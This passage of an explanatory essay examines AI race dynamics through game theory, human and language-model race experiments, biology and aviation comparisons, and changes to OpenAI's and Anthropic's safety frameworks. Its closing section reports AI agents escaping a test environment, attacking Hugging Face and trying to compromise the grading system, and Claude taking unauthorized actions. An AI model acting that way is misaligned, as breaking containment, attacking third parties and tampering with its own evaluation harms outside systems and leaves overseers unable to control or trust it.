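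A laggard makes a race more dangerous than an evenly matched race only if it is bitterly hostile to the leader and close enough to win by cutting corners. The leader may then take more risk too, partly to finish before the laggard can try to win that way. Stafford and colleagues compare this with runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind give up, and runners level with the leader have a fair chance without cheating, but a runner slightly behind can win only by cutting a corner.

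This complicates policies meant to hold a rival back. Restrictions could reduce the danger if they leave a hostile state far behind, but they could be more dangerous than no restrictions if they leave it only slightly behind. A government cannot use the model to predict which of these its restrictions would achieve.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weapon would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if deployed, and that neither state would deploy it at that risk. If research lowers the chance to 4%, one of them may decide to deploy it, which raises everyone's risk from zero to 4%. Once the states are willing to deploy, further research does reduce the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point after less research, because they are willing to deploy at a higher risk.

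*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) presents an earlier version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. It explains why openness about capabilities becomes safer than secrecy as luck matters more. Neglecting safety then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. States that know they are far apart spend much more on safety, while states that do not know where they stand keep taking risks in case the race is close.

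A developer may not show restraint even when it knows its rival is far behind. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, as saying that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By then the project had momentum and other purposes. Einstein's later remark about the bomb shows only what he would have done with better information, not what the government would have done.

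### What kind of game is it?

People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Whether this description fits depends on how dangerous the players think AI is.

Suppose that two states can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning safely is worth 10 to the winner and −10 to the loser, a catastrophe is worth −100 to each, and mutual restraint is worth 0. A state that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. These numbers are invented. If the states believe that the risk of catastrophe is 2% whoever builds the AI, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

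| Risk of 2% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −11.8, 7.8 |
| **A races** | 7.8, −11.8 | −2, −2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A prefers 7.8 to 0, and if B races, A prefers −2 to −11.8. The same is true for B, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. If they believe the risk is 20%, the payoffs change:

| Risk of 20% | B holds back | B races |
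|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −28, −12 |
| **A races** | −12, −28 | −20, −20 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, because 0 is better than −12, but still prefers to race if B races, because −20 is better than −28. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that a race to superintelligence is one. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the other. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. Each side needs only enough confidence that the other will hold back, and a promise to hold back if the other does could provide it.

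The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma when racing alone stops being attractive. With these numbers, that happens when 10(1 − p) falls below 100p, or at a risk p of about 9%. The payoff from losing does not appear in this calculation, so the fear of being beaten cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make trust harder. In the second table, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that B will. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10, A would need to be 67% sure that B will hold back.

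If both states racing is more dangerous than one racing alone, restraint can become the best choice whatever the other side does. Suppose the risk is 20% when one state races and 40% when both do. If B races, A gets −40 by racing too, but −28 by letting B win.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races runs a 15% risk of losing control of AI. For two evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race where luck plays a small part, their formulas imply that both would race if losing control were less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they would face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too. Above 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other does. If the loser gets 30% of the prize, the limits fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so sharing the benefits makes restraint easier. Human extinction seems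 more than 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

Governments' beliefs about the harm from losing control of AI matter more here than the actual harm. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm is growing, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This shows that officials have noticed the problem, but a government sacrifices far less by founding an institute than by giving up a lead.

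One complacent state is enough to start a race. If A believes the risk is 2% and B believes it is 20%, A races, and B then races because it expects −20 from racing and −28 from holding back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, cooperation between two countries becomes more stable when the perceived risks of accelerating exceed the advantage of being first, but acceleration can still continue. They expect it to continue until countries design ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side understands them and knows that the other does. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, so restraint in the model means slowing down rather than stopping.

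### Must the careful side win?

The main argument for racing despite the danger is that the more careful side has to win for its care to matter. Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that reportedly influenced policymakers in Washington. He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive advantage and fears that China will build it first. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his conclusion that "the free world's very survival" is at stake. He considers the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful", according to the 2026 essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*.

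Someone can believe that racing is dangerous and still argue that a careful country should race. Suppose that a careful country's AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 30% chance. If the careful country keeps to a prudent pace, it wins only 20% of the time, and the total risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. If it races, its own risk rises to 15%, but it wins 80% of the time, and the total risk falls to 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%. In this example, racing makes catastrophe less likely overall even though it makes the careful country's own AI more dangerous.

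Two further claims strengthen the case. Safety researchers may need the most capable systems, both to study and to help with the research, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety work too. And if the other side secretly broke a treaty, the side that kept it would lose the lead that Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety work.

But the calculation assumes that the careless rival does not respond. If it speeds up, its risk might rise from 30% to 50% and the careful country's chance of winning might fall back to 50%. The total risk would then be 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 50% = 32.5%, higher than the 26% without racing. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this a central objection in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that a country that races gives its rival a reason to race and makes restraint look impossible. They saw little sign in 2025 that an all-out race had begun, since governments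 were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download.

Katzke and Futerman grant Aschenbrenner's premises and argue that they count against his conclusion. If superintelligence would let the United States overpower a nuclear-armed state, that state has reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the United States can build it. The United States could avoid such an attack in three ways. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. The United States might keep its progress secret, but its rivals could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States would not have the lead that was supposed to leave time for safety.

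The American lead disappears if China can steal the models, but preventing theft gives China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. War games partly reflect what their players expect, so this is weak evidence about what Beijing would do. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would also worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in fighting.

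The conditions that would allow a decisive advantage would also make loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, rivals would have time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very rapid jump in capability. Control methods that worked on earlier systems may fail during such a jump, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. Even if developers kept control of the AI, the jump could put a company, a project leader or part of the security services in a position to overthrow American democracy.

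Advocates of racing can reply that losing the race could be dangerous even if winning it would not bring a decisive military advantage. If the advantage were large but limited, China would have less reason to start a war, and the United States would still have some reason to stay ahead. This weakens the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*, but it also weakens the original case for racing, because falling behind would not end the free world if the United States could later catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that a decisive advantage would require being many steps ahead in capability, a lead that theft, copying and sabotage would make hard to build.

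They also point out that obedient AI would not by itself prevent a seizure of power, a war or a gradual handover of decisions to machines. The remedies depend on laws, negotiation and public trust, which a country cannot speed up at will.

Katzke and Futerman do not settle whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what, but they say no country is in that position. They accept that a self-interested state might build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds. But an agreement that cut China's chance of building to below 10% would reverse the decision, so a treaty could be worth having even if it were far from perfect. Aschenbrenner's argument is much stronger against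 holding back alone than against trying to get both sides to hold back.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Threats might restrain rivals who do not trust one another. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reject an American Manhattan Project for AI because it assumes that rivals would accept "an enduring imbalance or omnicide" rather than act to prevent either, as Outlook Business quotes them. Their alternative is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to disable any superintelligence project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing data centres.

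The threat of sabotage can make racing alone less attractive even if neither side worries much about losing control of AI. In the first table, where the risk was only 2%, racing alone was worth 7.8. Suppose that a rival can sabotage the project 80% of the time and that the owner of a ruined project loses 5. Racing alone is then worth 0.2 × 7.8 − 0.8 × 5, or about −2.4, and holding back is better. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states would find sabotage much cheaper than a race, and so have good reason to threaten it.

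If better defences mean that sabotage succeeds only 20% of the time, racing alone is worth about 5.2 again. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect large AI projects to become much harder to hack, partly because AI can find and repair their weaknesses. Missiles might then be the only credible threat left. A state might fire on a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system there, and set off a nuclear war. The arrangement also requires both governments to believe in it beforehand, and a leader who thinks that superintelligence is fantasy will not expect an attack for trying to build it.

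Nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that governments know well, but AI keeps changing. Better algorithms and chips could eventually let a state train dangerous systems without the huge data centres that make good targets. For this reason Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect sabotage to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it. The delay could be valuable if researchers and diplomats used it well, but states could also waste it or, worse, spend it training AI systems to fight one another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether the policy would do more good than harm, since a race could also lead to nuclear war. The critics listed by Rendall and colleagues include David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. He has set out changes that the scheme would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

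An agreement with inspections would carry less risk of escalation, but inspectors face some of the same difficulties as saboteurs. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspection because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That expectation is doubtful while the companies closest to superintelligence earn their revenue by selling their models to the public, and can use the same kinds of chips to serve customers and to pursue superintelligence. Inspectors could still count chips and watch large data centres, which are hard to hide. But like saboteurs, they would miss dangerous projects if developers learned to build powerful systems with much less computing power.

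## Do people neglect safety when they race?

Game theory predicts that rivals will neglect safety if the prize is large and speed helps enough to win it. Real people may be more cautious than the players in a model, or worse at calculating. Researchers have tested people and language models in a game about AI development, and have measured the effects of competition in structural biology and air travel.

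### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 340 people complete an online game in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Unsafe development also earned more points per round. Two safe players earned 1 point each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

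The player who had gone further then won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen it in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. The loser faced no such risk and kept their small earnings from each round.

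Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% and kept the other rules the same. The table gives each player's expected points if both stick to one option, followed by the share of choices after the first round that were unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
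| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At 10%, unsafe development earns more points whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, players who must stick to one option face a trust dilemma. At 90%, two players who are always unsafe can expect about 7 points each instead of 59, yet people chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

Some of those choices were sensible. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a single unsafe choice carries a 10% risk of a setback but is enough to beat a rival who is always safe, so it raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. But people chose the unsafe option far more than once per race.

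Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who liked gambling would take more risks in the race. They found neither effect. They later added a version with a 10% maximum, in which people played significantly less safely. So players did respond to risk, but raising the maximum from 10% to 90% lowered the share of unsafe choices by only eight percentage points.

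The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. For a player who had just been safe and was in an average position, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

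The evidence that players copied their opponents is stronger than the evidence that falling behind made them take more risks, despite the paper's title. The effect of position only just reaches statistical significance, and loses it if the analysis leaves out what each player did in the first round. After making an unsafe choice themselves, players who were ahead even took slightly more risks than those who were behind. But the copying effect shrinks by half and narrowly misses significance in an analysis that allows each pair its own general level of risk-taking. The researchers found both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so a new experiment should check them.

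Every player in the experiment had a rival, so it didn't measure how many would have taken the same risks alone. The results therefore can't show that racing caused the risk-taking, though they do show that people accept large risks in a race and suggest that players react to each other.

The stakes were also tiny. A setback cost a player a few pounds in winnings but not the £2 fee for taking part, and people may gamble with such sums in ways they never would with a company. But the people who run AI companies may be more ambitious than the average online volunteer, and they compete for billions, so the game could either overstate or understate their risk-taking. It also left out the harm that neglecting safety can do to others, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players knew the exact odds, could not talk to each other and had no regulator. The 56% figure is therefore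 weak evidence of how often a real AI company would neglect safety. Players' tendency to take more risks when a rival did seems more likely to carry over to AI companies.

Theorists should be cautious too. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, players imitate whoever earns more. If they imitate reliably, unsafe play almost disappears at a maximum risk of 90%, which is very far from what people did. The model fits the data best when imitation is so weak that players choose almost at random.

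### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with the human players over the first five rounds of the two-player game. People were unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were more cautious than people, at 22% and 33%, while all three Google models were less cautious.

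Individual models also varied much less than people. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players. GPT-5-nano followed three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its races, and Claude Opus 5 followed only two patterns across all of its races. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54%, almost the same as people, but it played differently, with about half of its races fitting none of the eleven patterns.

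Some models responded to the maximum risk much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is close to the best strategy for two identical players under these payoffs. Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe decisions fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's barely changed, staying between 12% and 15%.

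Only two of the models played in larger groups, and neither became steadily more reckless as rivals were added:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

This is a poor test of the theory that more developers make a race more dangerous. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions. Pham and colleagues ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size, and they did not run a matching two-player version.

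In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, as one would expect if falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions described the company's executive as keen on risk, it was unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that the order reversed because unsafe choices move a player into the lead. Position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano.

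Instructions affected unsafe play much more than being ahead or behind did. Across the models that received the full range of descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious type to the least cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, a taste for gambling was almost unrelated to unsafe play. If companies let AI agents make such decisions, the agents' instructions could matter more than position in the race.

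It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models did not take this test and may have done better. Most of them were also small, cheap versions of their makers' models, so their behavior is weak evidence of how more capable systems would act.

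### Racing for scientific credit

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. A team that takes longer can produce a more accurate structure but runs a greater risk that a rival will publish first. This is a safety-performance tradeoff with scientific quality in place of safety. Researchers can measure it because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when each team collected its data and submitted its structure, and scores every structure for accuracy.

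Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the first published structures of 20,434 proteins. They counted a protein as the subject of a race if a second team had already submitted its own structure when the first team's became public. About 8% of the structures from ordinary university and company laboratories met this definition. But scientists choose their pace before they know whether a rival exists, so Hill and Stein also needed a measure of how much competition a scientist would expect. Because important proteins should attract more rivals, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using facts known in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from and the number of earlier papers about it.

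Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished their structures two and a half months sooner, but the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

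Adjusting for the size and complexity of the protein, in case important proteins are harder to study, reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10%. The same scientist also tended to do worse work on her more important proteins. The best evidence comes from a comparison with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to race, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories.

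Structural-genomics groups spent slightly longer on important proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. Quality fell as importance rose for both, but much less steeply for the structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein use these differences to estimate that competition led ordinary laboratories to finish important structures more than four months sooner and lowered the quality of those structures by 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that hidden difficulties affect both kinds of team equally. If the structural-genomics groups also race a little, the true effect on quality is larger.

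A direct comparison of structures that scientists raced to finish with those they didn't gives a less clear result. Scientists finished the raced structures about five months sooner, but the quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein think the difference in quality was small because their count of races is a noisy measure of the competition scientists feared. A scientist may rush because of a rival who never appears, or work calmly because she hasn't heard of a real one. That is plausible, but it means the finding that competition lowers quality depends on indirect measures of competition. The finding is supported by a survey experiment, in which researchers who read that a hypothetical project was very competitive expected to work faster and carry out fewer quality checks.

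By one common standard, about 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures were too coarse for designing drugs. Later teams repaired most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Competition also gave other scientists the first version of each structure sooner, which has some value. But a developer that lost control of a powerful AI system might not be able to correct the mistake afterward.

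### Airlines after deregulation

Air travel is a closer comparison with AI, because carelessness can kill people. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined the accident records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and taxes, as a share of sales) was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was about 7% lower. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

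The result for all airlines fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, which suggests that the link is not just due to good managers producing both profits and safety. The link was strongest among the smaller airlines and unclear among the largest. In a separate analysis of less serious incidents between 1981 and 1986, small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of profit margin.

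There are several possible reasons. An airline that is short of cash may postpone maintenance or training, and one that is close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash because its owners are not liable for all the damage. Rose also suggests that the safety regulator may supervise the largest airlines more strictly. Her data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Rose's accident data show no increase in risk after 1978, when the United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes. One might have expected an increase, because fierce competition usually reduces profits. The old controls had suppressed competition on price, and Rose recalled in a separate review that many people worried the good safety record of American jets depended on those controls. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, fatal accidents fell from an average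 of 6.3 a year under regulation to 3.8 afterwards, and passenger deaths fell from an average of 168 a year to 122.

These figures do not show that competition made flying safer. Accident rates had been falling for decades as aircraft and air traffic control improved, and they might have fallen faster without deregulation. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a small increase in risk would be hard to detect. But any harm from competition was too small to reverse this long decline, which counts against the idea that competition always produces a race to the bottom. It matters that the government deregulated only prices and routes, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept its power to set safety standards and ground aircraft.

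### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators do not always withstand commercial pressure. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in 2011, when American Airlines was about to place a huge order with Airbus, Boeing chose to put new engines on its existing 737, a quicker and cheaper option.

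The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had told airlines that 737 pilots would not need simulator training for the new model, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if they did. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

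In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs on the 737 MAX and protect its schedule. It also found that the FAA had delegated too much of its oversight to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had only one major rival, so the pressure came from the intensity of the competition rather than the number of competitors. But one case cannot show how often such pressure leads to harm, and Boeing might have cut costs even as a monopoly. Regulators left the plane in service after the first crash and grounded it only after the second.

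### What kept airlines careful

Airlines had reasons to be careful that structural biologists lacked. Crashes are public, and investigators usually find the cause. Airlines and manufacturers must compensate the victims' families, and their insurers can charge more for a poor record. The FAA can ground a plane. Passengers can choose another airline, although they rarely know enough to judge its safety. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines seldom compete openly on safety, so customers' choices probably explain less of the improvement than regulation and technology do.

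AI companies have repeat customers, who reward them for preventing everyday failures. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and they can hardly tell which developer offers that protection.

AI accidents are only partly visible. Users notice many ordinary mistakes, but a company may keep quiet about failures during training or internal use. Aviation also had decades of smaller accidents that engineers could learn from, whereas loss of control over a very capable AI system might come with few earlier accidents of the same kind. Visibility is also not enough to stop people from rushing. Scientists still rush to solve protein structures, even though anyone can look up the quality of the result, because the credit goes to whoever finishes first.

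Liability gives AI developers a reason to prevent ordinary harms, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe. AI differs most from aviation in how it is regulated. No authority covers both the United States and China, and one that did would also need to know what to inspect. The FAA can base its standards on a long record of what makes aircraft crash, but nobody has such a record for AI systems more capable than any yet built.

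## How has competition changed what AI companies and governments do?

No regulator certifies new AI models as the FAA certifies aircraft, so the leading developers have published their own rules, called safety frameworks. These list dangerous capabilities and the precautions a company will take if a model acquires them. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, and Anthropic revised its own in 2026, to take account of what competitors do. Both companies explained their reasoning, so the revisions are good evidence of how competition affects safety. The evidence is imperfect because a company that wants to relax a rule to increase revenue can blame its rivals.

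### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises. For example, if a model could help people build biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. This commitment did not depend on what anyone else did.

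OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. Otherwise, OpenAI promises not to deploy models with "High" or "Critical" capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models with "High" capability could significantly increase an existing danger of such harm, and those with "Critical" capability could create an unprecedented one. Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI must confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are.

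Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI's model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's equally capable model refuses only 50%. Anyone who wants that help will go to the rival, so OpenAI's strictness prevents little harm. OpenAI could cut its refusals to 60% and still be the more careful of the two. If other companies had this exception, they could do the same, and the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. The main obstacle is the condition about overall risk, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met it.

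Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception when OpenAI introduced it. A less conspicuous passage could have a similar effect. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. OpenAI promises to announce any use of the exception, but it doesn't promise to announce when this consideration affects the group's decision.

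OpenAI changed its testing at the same time. Every model the framework covers now goes through automated tests, and experts follow with slower studies if the safety group asks for them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that testing has to keep up because the company can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major training run. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023.

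Competition is a plausible cause of shorter reviews, because a rival may launch first while a company is still testing. But better training methods would have led even a monopolist to release models more often. Testing more often can also make each test less thorough. For this reason, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six in October 2024.

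Companies sometimes delay a release for safety testing despite competition. In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei ordered more tests, a decision he called painful. They took almost a week and cleared the model, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. So a company can keep to a safety rule under pressure from rivals and investors when the delay lasts a few days, but this would be much harder if the delay lasted months.

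### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause on February 24, 2026. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

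Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post about the revision. It could no longer tell clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, some safeguards might be beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

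A company without rivals would face the same unclear tests and the same hackers, but it could keep its promise by waiting. Waiting is much more expensive when a competitor can take the company's customers in the meantime. Competition therefore probably explains why Anthropic gave up the promise, though not why a pause had become likely. Anthropic may also have had a financial motive, since a long pause would delay revenue even for a monopolist and Anthropic sold shares to the public only nine months later.

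Anthropic feared that it would pause while careless rivals did not. It says this has not happened yet, but it weakened its promise in advance, much as structural biologists rush because of rivals who may never appear.

Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. The commitments that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

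| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

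None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, the most dangerous situation in models of racing. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to. Matching the precautions of careful rivals is a sensible strategy in a trust dilemma, where restraint is worthwhile only if others show it too. But a developer needs good information about its rivals to do this, and Anthropic expects it will often have to guess.

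The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Such distrust could make later cooperation harder, because a company has less reason to slow down in return for a promise that its rival may withdraw.

### Practices that spread from one company to another

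Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei calls this a "race to the top." When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks the recruit to explain why to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

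Safety frameworks are the clearest example. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its announcement. Some companies also followed it in using filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI acknowledges some borrowing in footnotes to its 2025 framework. It notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework from Meta informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. According to GovAI, company frameworks also became a foundation for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. These laws require what was once a voluntary practice, even of companies that would not have copied it.

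The practices that spread, such as publishing a framework or filtering dangerous questions, don't put a company far behind its rivals. The promise to pause could have made Anthropic fall behind, and it did not last even there. Competition for staff and reputation seems able to spread precautions that hardly slow a developer down, which is useful, but a race most threatens the precautions that do slow developers down.

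Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works best for a company that leads, but that staying in the lead accelerates the whole field. Thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its own safety standards are still far too low.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses that followed

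In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated worldwide pause or slowdown, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The request seemed more urgent the next month, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to compromise the system grading the test. The law firm Holland & Knight calls the incident the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

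The immediate causes were poor containment and models that pursued their task in ways nobody had asked for. Competition may have left OpenAI less time to secure its tests, but the incident does not show that, since a developer without rivals could make the same mistake. Anthropic had less severe incidents, one of which involved a misconfigured test environment.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. It also slowed other development and temporarily stopped work on its next model, Astra. By September 1, Anthropic had paused some training too. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and they could return only after meeting set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

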